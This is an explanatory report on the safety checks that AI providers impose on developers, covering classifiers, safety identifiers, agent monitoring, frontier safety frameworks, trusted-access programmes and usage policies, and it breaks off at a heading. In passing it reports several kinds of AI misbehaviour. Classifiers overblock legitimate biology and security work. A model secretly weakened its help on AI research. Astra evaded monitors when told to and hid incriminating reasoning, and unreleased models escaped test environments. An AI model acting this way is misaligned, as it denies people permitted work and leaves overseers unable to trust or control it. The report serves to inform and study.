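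Microsoft can scan an agent's work at four points: the user's message, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer. An agent inherits its model's filter settings unless the developer gives it its own, which replace the model's completely. If the firm sets strict filters on the model but gives its refund agent looser ones that cover only messages and answers, nothing scans the tool calls. A control on a model can label a message without blocking it, but a control on an agent must also block, so the firm can't first run a label-only trial in which staff compare the labels with their own judgement.

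### How OpenAI's compulsory checks work

OpenAI introduced safety classifiers with GPT-5 that score requests for risk. High-risk requests first lead to an error and a warning email. If they continue, usually for seven days, the developer loses access to the model. OpenAI doesn't publish how many requests trigger a warning, and says its criteria may change. Its description of the classifiers mentions only GPT-5, but the sample code beside it called GPT-6.1 Terra in November 2026, so developers should expect the checks on newer models too.

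If a small business's only programmer is on holiday for a fortnight and the seven-day warning goes to her inbox, the chatbot could be shut off before she reads it. The business should have such warnings sent to an address that several people read. AWS customers need to do the same, because AWS may suspend those who don't answer its questions about possible violations.

OpenAI can also act against one end user instead of the whole organisation. Its mildest step is *delayed streaming*. When it suspects a violation, it may hold back the reply while it runs more checks, and the text starts to appear only if the reply passes. OpenAI suggests displaying a loading symbol during the wait, since users may otherwise assume that the chatbot has broken.

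The next step depends on the safety identifier sent with the request. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier, and all future requests with it return an error. For now it does this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. Suppose the firm has 20,000 customers and one of them keeps asking for help with a nerve agent. Without identifiers, OpenAI can't tell which customer is asking, and all 20,000 could lose the chatbot.

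For hacking, the procedure is similar but more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company adds automated safeguards to models it classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity under its safety framework. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access temporarily. The suspension may cover the whole organisation if it sends no user identifiers, or only the affected user if it does, after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends". The seven days here seem to be the length of the suspension, whereas under the biology and chemistry checks a firm has seven days to fix the problem.

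### The limits of safety identifiers

An identifier works only as well as the developer's login system. OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, but a blocked visitor could then continue by opening a new session, and the shop's account would still be at risk. OpenAI therefore asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

OpenAI may also block a customer by mistake, and it says that it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. The firm could give her a new identifier in seconds, but to OpenAI this would look like the evasion it wants developers to prevent. OpenAI doesn't say how a developer should handle this, so the firm would do well to contact OpenAI first and keep a record.

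Developers can at least find out what has happened to an affected identifier. OpenAI's *Safety* reference describes a notice, marked as either a warning or a deactivation, that their software can retrieve. A shop that sends these notices to its support staff could speak to a customer after a warning instead of waiting for the customer to complain.

Despite these gaps, the firm should send identifiers, which take a programmer only a few lines of code.

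### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic builds compulsory classifiers into its recent Claude models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5 that a shop might choose to save money. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sorts refusals into five categories:

- help with hacking
- help with biological harm
- help with developing competing AI models
- attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
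- "general harms", meaning any other area of the usage policy

The third and fourth seem to protect Anthropic's business at least as much as the public. The fourth can also affect ordinary developers. If the appliance firm's instructions tell the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before deciding on a refund, a fairly common technique, the classifier may refuse the request. Anthropic advises rewriting the instructions, because it recommends no other model for such requests.

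The API returns a refusal as a normal response with a code in it, not as an error, so if the firm's software checks only for errors, the customer may get a blank message. The developer can arrange for another Claude model to answer instead, but this *fallback* isn't automatic in the API, and for Haiku the firm has to run the retry from its own software. A refusal can also come halfway through an answer, and then the software should discard the part already written.

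Anthropic charges for refusals involving biology, competing models and extracted reasoning, even when the model has written nothing. It says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in these categories. A legitimate biologist stopped by the classifier by mistake therefore pays for the refusal, while a hacker stopped before any output does not.

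### What the checks cover, and what they leave out

| Check | The developer's choice | What it covers | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Off until the developer uses it | Thirteen categories of content, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Nothing, unless the developer's software acts |
| Google's adjustable filters | Off by default on current models | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content | Google blocks the reply |
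| Azure's default filters | On, adjustable, off only with approval | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, jailbreaks, protected material | Azure blocks it |
| Google's fixed filters | None | Child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information | Google blocks it |
| OpenAI's safety classifiers | None | Mainly biology and chemistry | A delay or an error, then loss of access |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | None, on models classed as High or Critical | Suspicious hacking activity | An error or a temporary suspension |
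| Anthropic's classifiers | None, on recent models | The five categories above | A refusal, or an answer from another model |

OpenAI's optional moderation tool and its compulsory checks hardly overlap. None of the tool's thirteen categories specifically covers biological weapons. The closest category covers advice on illicit acts that involves violence or obtaining a weapon, and a neutrally worded question about growing a pathogen might not resemble that. The compulsory checks concentrate on dangerous science and hacking and do little to stop racial abuse. A developer who skips the optional tool, assuming that OpenAI "already moderates everything", therefore has only the model's own refusals to stop hateful replies.

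Those refusals matter a lot, and they may be why Google leaves its filters off by default. But a firm with one programmer will probably keep whatever defaults it gets. Hate speech and sexual content pose much the same problem across products, so providers could filter them by default and let specialists opt out. Microsoft does roughly this, and the argument that only developers know their own products doesn't explain why other providers don't.

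That argument is stronger for the harms specific to the firm. The chatbot might promise a refund that the shop doesn't give, tell a customer that a sparking toaster is safe, reveal somebody else's order, quote the wrong guarantee or discuss elections. Google's fixed filter might catch some leaks of personal information, and Anthropic's "general harms" might include something relevant, though Anthropic doesn't say enough for a developer to count on it. No default filter in the table covers the rest. Microsoft comes closest, with optional controls that are still in preview. One checks whether an answer is *grounded*, meaning supported by the documents given to the model, which could catch an invented refund policy. It doesn't yet work for agents.

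OpenAI also monitors what some agents do. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that examines an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misunderstood its instructions while transferring sensitive data, gaining access to it or making destructive changes. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that the system covers OpenAI's Astra models. It monitors requests made through the Responses API but not the Chat Completions API. Monitored requests can trigger alerts, and OpenAI can stop the conversation if the developer uses certain methods of carrying context from one request to the next.

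Even where it applies, this system can't replace an employee who approves refunds. It runs alongside the agent, so the money may have left before the system flags a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't bring it back. A refund to the wrong card also doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of mistake OpenAI names.

### Open weights

When the firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines, none of these provider checks applies. Meta, for example, does not run a classifier on the requests or email warnings, and only the firm can block a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents. The firm therefore needs its own filters, logs, rules for banning people and someone to read the alerts.

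Llama 4's documentation and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* both leave filtering to the developer, and other companies do the same. A card in NVIDIA's model catalogue, for example, makes users responsible for inputs and outputs and tells them to put guardrails in place before deployment.

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), from the company that hosts the download, recommends the model for privacy-aware uses such as document analysis and personal assistants, because it can run on the user's own hardware. Yet the results it reproduces include a violation rate of 26.4 per cent on CI Memories, a test of whether a model with stored personal details reveals them where they don't belong. The rate was 12.1 per cent for Google's Gemma4-31B and 53.4 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B. A firm that runs the model on its own hardware protects its data from the provider, but this doesn't stop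 the chatbot from telling one customer about another. The firm would have to prevent that itself, most simply by never giving the model more than one customer's records at a time.

Renting an open-weight model from a host can restore part of the protection. Microsoft applies its default filters to the models it sells directly through Azure, except some audio models, so customers should check whether their model is covered. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for abuse detection, but exempts the open-weight ones, including gpt-oss-safeguard.

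### Who reads the customers' messages

Compulsory checks require the provider's systems to read what customers type. The toaster complaint includes an order number, mentions an injury and makes something like a threat, and the customer who wrote it probably expects only the shop to see it.

On Azure, Microsoft looks for patterns that suggest repeated abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and replies. AI models review the sample by default, and employees review it where necessary. The automated review stores nothing. Text set aside for employees stays in the customer's chosen region, and reviewers for deployments in the European Economic Area also work in that area. Customers can avoid the storage and human review with Microsoft's approval, although automated review may continue. Microsoft may ask them to accept human review again if it finds signs of severe or recurring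 abuse.

These terms can change quickly. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that detection was fully automated and that AWS neither stored customers' text nor had people review it. By October, the version for AWS's European cloud said that AWS keeps all traffic to the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, and that its staff may read whatever a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic or OpenAI. Some large customers can have Claude traffic exempted until the end of 2026. If a company wrote its privacy notice in April and upgraded to Fable in the autumn, the notice could now be false.

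Developers who want more privacy may get less help when the provider blocks their requests. Some OpenAI customers have *zero data retention*, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. The cybersecurity checks still apply to them. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of a reply, presumably because it has no stored traffic to search for patterns. When OpenAI stops one of these customers' agents, it may be unable to explain why in detail, and the conversation can't resume.

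Safety identifiers pose a smaller privacy risk. OpenAI recommends hashing, which turns an email address or customer number into a code that doesn't display the original. But anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one in the same way and look for matches. A hashed customer number reveals less because outsiders are unlikely to have a list of customer numbers.

### Scientists who trip the alarm

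Compulsory checks cause the most trouble for people who do legitimate work in the fields the checks cover. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a biomedical researcher says they left the company's coding agent working overnight before a deadline and found it had stopped with a biosecurity warning. Another post is a complaint about a blocked question on whether the acidity inside cells changes while a virus replicates. A diabetes researcher reports extra checks on every turn of the conversation. A virologist in Taiwan with a paid personal account can't apply for trusted access, OpenAI's route to fewer restrictions, because their university has no institutional account.

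People who post in such a thread are already annoyed, so it can't show how often the checks go wrong. Most of them also use OpenAI's own products instead of building on the API. But several independently say that getting the restrictions lifted requires going through an institution, while many scientists pay for their own tools. One immunology student proposed checking individuals' identity, qualifications and publications every year, which seems reasonable to try.

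OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says an extra check doesn't mean the user has broken a rule. Its general advice is that users whose requests fail can narrow them, leave out procedural detail they don't need, or send support the request's ID and a short description of the task. This is fair advice for someone proofreading a paper, but it helps much less with planning an experiment, because the scientist wants to know the procedure.

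Anthropic admits in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative, it says, was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. The threshold formula for filters also leads to broad blocking. If missing a weapons-maker is a million times as bad as blocking an honest question, the filter should act whenever the chance of misuse exceeds about one in a million, and a great many honest questions will exceed that. Anthropic also makes false alarms less disruptive by passing blocked questions in its own apps to the less capable Claude Opus 5. A student asking about enzymes may barely notice the difference, but a drug designer probably will.

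In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. The drop was mostly in everyday health, clinical and educational questions. Anthropic gave no absolute number of fallbacks, so readers can't tell how many legitimate questions the classifier still blocks, and it didn't report how many dangerous ones now get past. In December, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still advised against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development. It also warned that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block.

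Commercial pressure seems to have helped reduce interventions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. With the September release that Axios described, Anthropic promised some users roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

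According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the model would identify requests about developing frontier language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison records the outcry when people noticed this passage. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible, with a stated reason for each refusal in the API. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the whole category of restriction removed. For a developer, the visibility matters most. If a provider secretly makes answers worse, a firm that sells software to laboratories will probably blame its own code. If the refusals are visible, the firm can test which of its customers' questions are refused, write a sensible message for those cases and switch providers if there are too many.

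## What is a formal safety framework, and how does it reach the developer?

OpenAI's compulsory checks on hacking and Anthropic's on biology exist because of the companies' formal safety frameworks, which the appliance firm may never read. A safety framework is a document in which a provider names a few severe risks from its own models, describes how capable a model would have to be to pose each one, and promises safeguards for any model that reaches that level. Nearly everything in it concerns what the provider does during training, testing and release. Developers notice it only indirectly, usually when a request fails or when they have to apply for access to a model.

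### From a named danger to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

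Each capability has two levels. A model is *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* if it creates an unprecedented one. In biology, for instance, a High model meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell the model.

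OpenAI runs automated tests to find out which level a model has reached. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals. It decides beforehand what scores would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. If more evidence is needed, it can commission a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders. The results go into a Capabilities Report. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and how well that protection works.

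An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisers' position is fairly weak because the leadership they advise appoints them and can act without them, and the framework states that they have no power to "filibuster".

The standard they apply is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought version 2 clearly better than the previous version but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't give a level of assurance. This complaint, much like the one about guides without a pass mark, seems fair, because someone who read only the framework couldn't tell whether a filter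 that stops 95 per cent of attacks would be good enough.

### How the other three differ

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross the first by helping people with basic technical training produce known kinds, and the second by replacing the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies. The fourth covers automated research, and a model would cross it if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

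Hacking isn't one of the four, but Anthropic's API has a compulsory classifier for it. So a provider may impose a check on developers that no threshold in its framework requires, and developers can't tell from the framework alone which requests will fail.

Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Full outside review of a report is required only when a model has reached the automated-research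 threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It also addresses models that might undermine human control. Before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

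Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the framework covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta tests each model before and after adding safeguards, and promises reports that explain why it released the model and the limits of its tests.

The four lists overlap most on biology and differ on persuasion. Google DeepMind's includes a level for manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and now relies partly on a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. This moved some of the work from OpenAI, which had been required to measure its models for persuasion, to the developers who build on those models and must follow the ban.

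### Framework and guide, point by point

| | Safety framework | Responsible-use guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is at issue | The provider's, from training to release | The developer's, from first idea to complaints |
| Which harms | A few catastrophes, such as a biological attack | Anything the product might do wrong, such as inventing a refund |
| What triggers action | A model reaches, or may soon reach, a level of capability | Somebody decides to build or change a product |
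| What evidence it takes | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests that the developer designs and judges |
| Who decides | The provider's chief executive, after internal advice | The developer |
| Who checks | Staff, the board, and outside testers in some cases | Usually nobody |
| What the public sees | Summaries, with redactions | Nothing |

The rows on evidence and checking show the widest gap. The appliance firm can try its 200 awkward questions and launch once it is satisfied, and no one will ask to see the results. OpenAI has to write its results down, show them to a group that can recommend against release, and publish a summary. It also investigates employees' reports that it has broken the policy. But OpenAI chooses the tests and the passing scores, and brings in outside testers only when it judges that a release warrants them and good ones are available. In both cases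 the company that wants to launch the product decides whether it is safe enough, though the framework requires OpenAI to explain its decision.

### From a cybersecurity rating to a stopped task

OpenAI's ratings already affect cheap, ordinary models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI applies extra automated safeguards to every API model that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If the appliance firm chose Luna to save money, its customers' questions about toasters would therefore pass through those safeguards.

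The first Critical rating came soon afterwards. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that level for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's protected area and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

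One way for a model to reach Critical is to produce such attacks, without human help, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The evidence OpenAI described comes from browser software and an operating system, so the rating involved some extrapolation. The extrapolation was in the cautious direction, and the framework allows it because test scores are one input to an overall judgement.

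The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra did so first. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until 28 August, and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was already under way; the title refers to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reports that in late September the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it now wants before large training runs. OpenAI therefore explained the new safeguards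 in posts and a system card while the framework itself had yet to be revised.

Those safeguards address malicious users and the danger that the model attacks something without being instructed to. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users' requests more reliably. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers serve as a backup for requests the model should have refused, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

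OpenAI runs its misalignment monitoring against the second danger whenever the model uses tools. It estimated that the similar system inside the company uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to, and that it reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

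An ordinary developer is more likely to run into the monitoring than the refusals. OpenAI warns that the monitoring may interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agents. In OpenAI's own apps, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. If the appliance firm built its refund agent on Astra, its software would need to handle a stop partway through a task, for instance by recording each completed step so that a restarted agent didn't refund the same customer twice.

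OpenAI's specialised hacking models follow the same pattern. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. If it detects suspicious traffic to either model, it can suspend the end user responsible if the developer sends safety identifiers, or the whole organisation if the developer doesn't. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November), describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, connects this emphasis with the summer's incidents, in which models escaped from their test environments.

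### Trusted access

These checks also obstruct security defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refuse defenders' requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

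Through trusted access, OpenAI gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an earlier arrangement, with more precise safeguards for verified defenders and a separate, more permissive model for specialists. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) set out two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters on cybersecurity from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security research.

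OpenAI tested how often each combination would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused, so a security firm that needs such work would gain little from Blue. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, though. Blue is probably more useful for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or analysing malware, but OpenAI gives no comparable figure for those.

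OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them and has them sign legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys. But Daybreak accepts individuals as well as organisations, which should help people like the Taiwanese virologist who couldn't get biology access without an institutional account.

Approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a consultancy can't pass its access on to clients. Red access needs a separate application, and GPT-6 Cyber also requires a list of the internet addresses that may send requests. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* offers a general name that developers can use in their code instead of naming a specific model. The name defaults to GPT-5.6 Cyber, but OpenAI warns that the model behind such a name can change. Developers who want to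 know which model, and which rating, their software depends on should name the exact model.

### Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons

Anthropic's chain begins with ASL-3, the third of the "AI Safety Levels" around which it built earlier versions of its policy. A model that could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3 protections. In October 2024, before any model had them, Anthropic (2026) outlined a plan with four layers, still available on its page of policy updates:

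- **Access controls**, which adjust the safeguards to the kind of user.
- **Real-time classifiers** on prompts and replies. The one on replies updates its score as the model writes, so that it can step in before the answer is complete.
- **Slower monitoring** after the event, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model.
- **Rapid response** to new jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers on them.

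Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for them, but could no longer rule it out. The input and output classifiers came from research that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published that year as *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The guides similarly recommend that developers write a policy first and then build a filter to enforce it.

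The classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that a successor system had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. The new system used about a fortieth of the computing of a simpler design that ran a full classifier on every exchange, mainly because a lightweight check screens every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious.

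At 100,000 messages a day, a rate of 0.38 per cent would mean 380 extra refusals a day, and 0.05 per cent would mean 50. The appliance firm should see far fewer, because Anthropic measured these rates on traffic that includes students and scientists, while the firm's customers mostly ask about kettles. The same averages are far too low for a company that sells software to biologists. They also don't apply to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

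Version 3.4 of the policy commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. It sets no maximum for false alarms, so Anthropic could comply and still block many honest questions. Trusted users can get exemptions. The 2024 plan gave two criteria for them, the applicant's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and treated vetting as a substitute for the safeguards that Anthropic relaxes. The policy doesn't tell developers how a laboratory should apply or how long a decision takes.

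### One system or two?

Frameworks and guides have a good deal in common, but they don't form a single system in which the provider guards against catastrophes and the developer against everything else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote separately to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, draws on NIST's risk management framework, as does some of the guidance for developers. The access programmes that stem from frameworks also come with ordinary advice. Daybreak's members, for example, should run their agents in isolation, monitor them and define which systems they may touch.

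OpenAI's framework allows three arguments for safeguards against malicious users: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that OpenAI's monitors will catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. These also correspond to measures that would appear in a developer guide as refusals, abuse monitoring and "know your customer".

Developer guidance and formal safety frameworks do not form one system, because a provider's judgement that a model is safe to release hardly depends on what developers do. The illustrative safeguards in OpenAI's framework are all measures OpenAI itself would take, such as training, classifiers, bans and identity checks. Anthropic's plan relies on its own classifiers and access controls, and Meta's account on its own data filtering, training and product guardrails. None of the three counts a filter that an independent developer installs.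 OpenAI's cybersecurity page advises developers to review every sensitive tool call before it runs, but states that these reviews are separate from the API's safeguards.

Providers have a good reason to leave developers' filters out. An attacker can choose which product to attack, so for catastrophic misuse the least protected product matters more than the average one. An attacker could also open a developer account and install no filter. A provider that relied on developers' filters would have to inspect every one, and building its own would still be safer.

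Developers do affect the provider's safeguards in smaller ways. Safety identifiers help OpenAI with monitoring, and the customer's own security matters somewhat in Daybreak, since OpenAI requires the hardware keys. Yet OpenAI only "strongly" encourages members who use its coding agent to turn on automatic review of risky actions, even though it gives them models with weaker restrictions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, which might affect a cloud company but would hardly affect a business with one programmer.

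Developers also get information from the frameworks, which help them more in this respect than the general guides do. OpenAI publishes its framework results in system cards, which also include measurements of a kind the guides lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If the refund agent read 10,000 such attacks, about 21 would succeed, down from about 377 with the earlier model. The attacks came from an automated attacker of the sort OpenAI also uses in training, so people with new ideas may well succeed more often. Even so, the figure is more useful than general advice to be careful when the firm decides whether to keep a human in charge of refunds.

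Responsible-use guidance and formal safety frameworks are therefore better described as separate systems that meet at a few points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into research, internal use and external deployment, and developers deal only with the last. The division leaves a gap for harms that are serious but not catastrophic. If a chatbot told hundreds of customers that a sparking toaster was safe, some might die, but the toll would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. No framework rating would change, and preventing those deaths would be up to the developer.

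### Models that anyone can download

With open weights, the provider can no longer monitor or vet users, and people with modest skill can train the refusals away. Only part of one of OpenAI's three arguments still applies, namely that users can't get dangerous help because the model never learned the necessary information or has had it thoroughly removed. The framework lists filtering training data and "unlearning" as possible safeguards, but says that many of its listed techniques need more research.

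OpenAI's framework doesn't forbid releasing weights, but it treats a release as a change that can make earlier reports on a model inapplicable. It recommends that testers fine-tune the model first, since attackers could do the same. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, found that the result still fell short of the High threshold, and released the original weights. A model that reached High would be very hard to release openly under these rules, though the framework doesn't rule it out. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other company. Another company's open release could therefore lead to weaker safeguards on OpenAI's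 API.

Anthropic's policy requires precautions against the theft of model weights. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of those precautions, so a model covered by them is in practice closed.

Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases. This is the right aim, but tests with safeguards in place are less informative for open models. Meta tests models before and after adding safeguards. The result with safeguards is the one that matters for a closed model, because users can't remove them, but the result without safeguards is a better guide to what a determined person could do with an open model. Of the protections Meta describes, the filtering of training data is the most likely to remain effective after someone downloads a model, because users can undo the safety training and the download doesn't include the product-level guardrails.

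Meta judged Muse Glimmer too weak to count as frontier AI. If the appliance firm chose that model, its chatbot's safety from catastrophic misuse would depend mainly on the model's limited capabilities, which is reasonable for customer support.

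## How can voluntary guidance become binding without a law that commands it?

A provider can copy a recommendation into the contract for its API or the licence for its weights. In a negligence case, a court can treat published advice as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, and a regulator can act against a firm that falsely claims to follow it. A legislature can offer a *safe harbour*, a legal defence for firms that follow a recognised voluntary framework. Contract is strongest day to day, because a provider can cut off a developer without going to court. Negligence law matters most once somebody has been hurt. Licences are becoming less useful for this as more companies release models without restrictions on use, and safe harbours cover less than some summaries suggest.

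### The same advice as a recommendation and as a rule

Anthropic's help page *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* recommends that developers tell users of external products that they are dealing with an AI, and have a qualified professional review sensitive material before consumers see it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes versions of both compulsory. Every consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review "high-risk" advice and decisions before anyone relies on them, and the person affected must be told that AI helped to produce them. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the developer, limit its access, or suspend or close the account.

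The help page's title is a question about how to avoid violating the policy, so a developer who read nothing else could easily think both measures were optional. The page also recommends using Claude as a moderation filter, which really is optional because the policy doesn't require it.

The high-risk rules cover eleven areas, including legal and medical advice, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* described an earlier version as applying to "consumer-facing" uses. The current version applies to anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation in one of these areas, so it also covers an employer that ranks job applicants internally. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives the current version's effective date as 12 November 2026 in *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The rules don't cover general information, such as how a treatment works, or cases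 where the model applies a fixed rule that leaves it no judgement to make about the individual.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are similar but less exact. Developers may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and may not automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement", whereas Anthropic specifies when the review must happen and what power the reviewer must have. OpenAI also doesn't generally require developers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, though its ban on deceit and impersonation would probably cover a chatbot that claimed to be human.

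Neither company's policy requires ordinary developers to install a content filter, run a set of test questions or provide a complaints button, so most of what the guides recommend stays voluntary even for paying customers. Following the guides could even put a developer in breach of contract. They recommend attacking one's own product before launch, but Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection without its prior authorisation, and OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI's own guide recommends these tests, so they should not count as unsolicited. A firm that builds on Claude would be wise to ask Anthropic for authorisation first.

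### What a breach can cost

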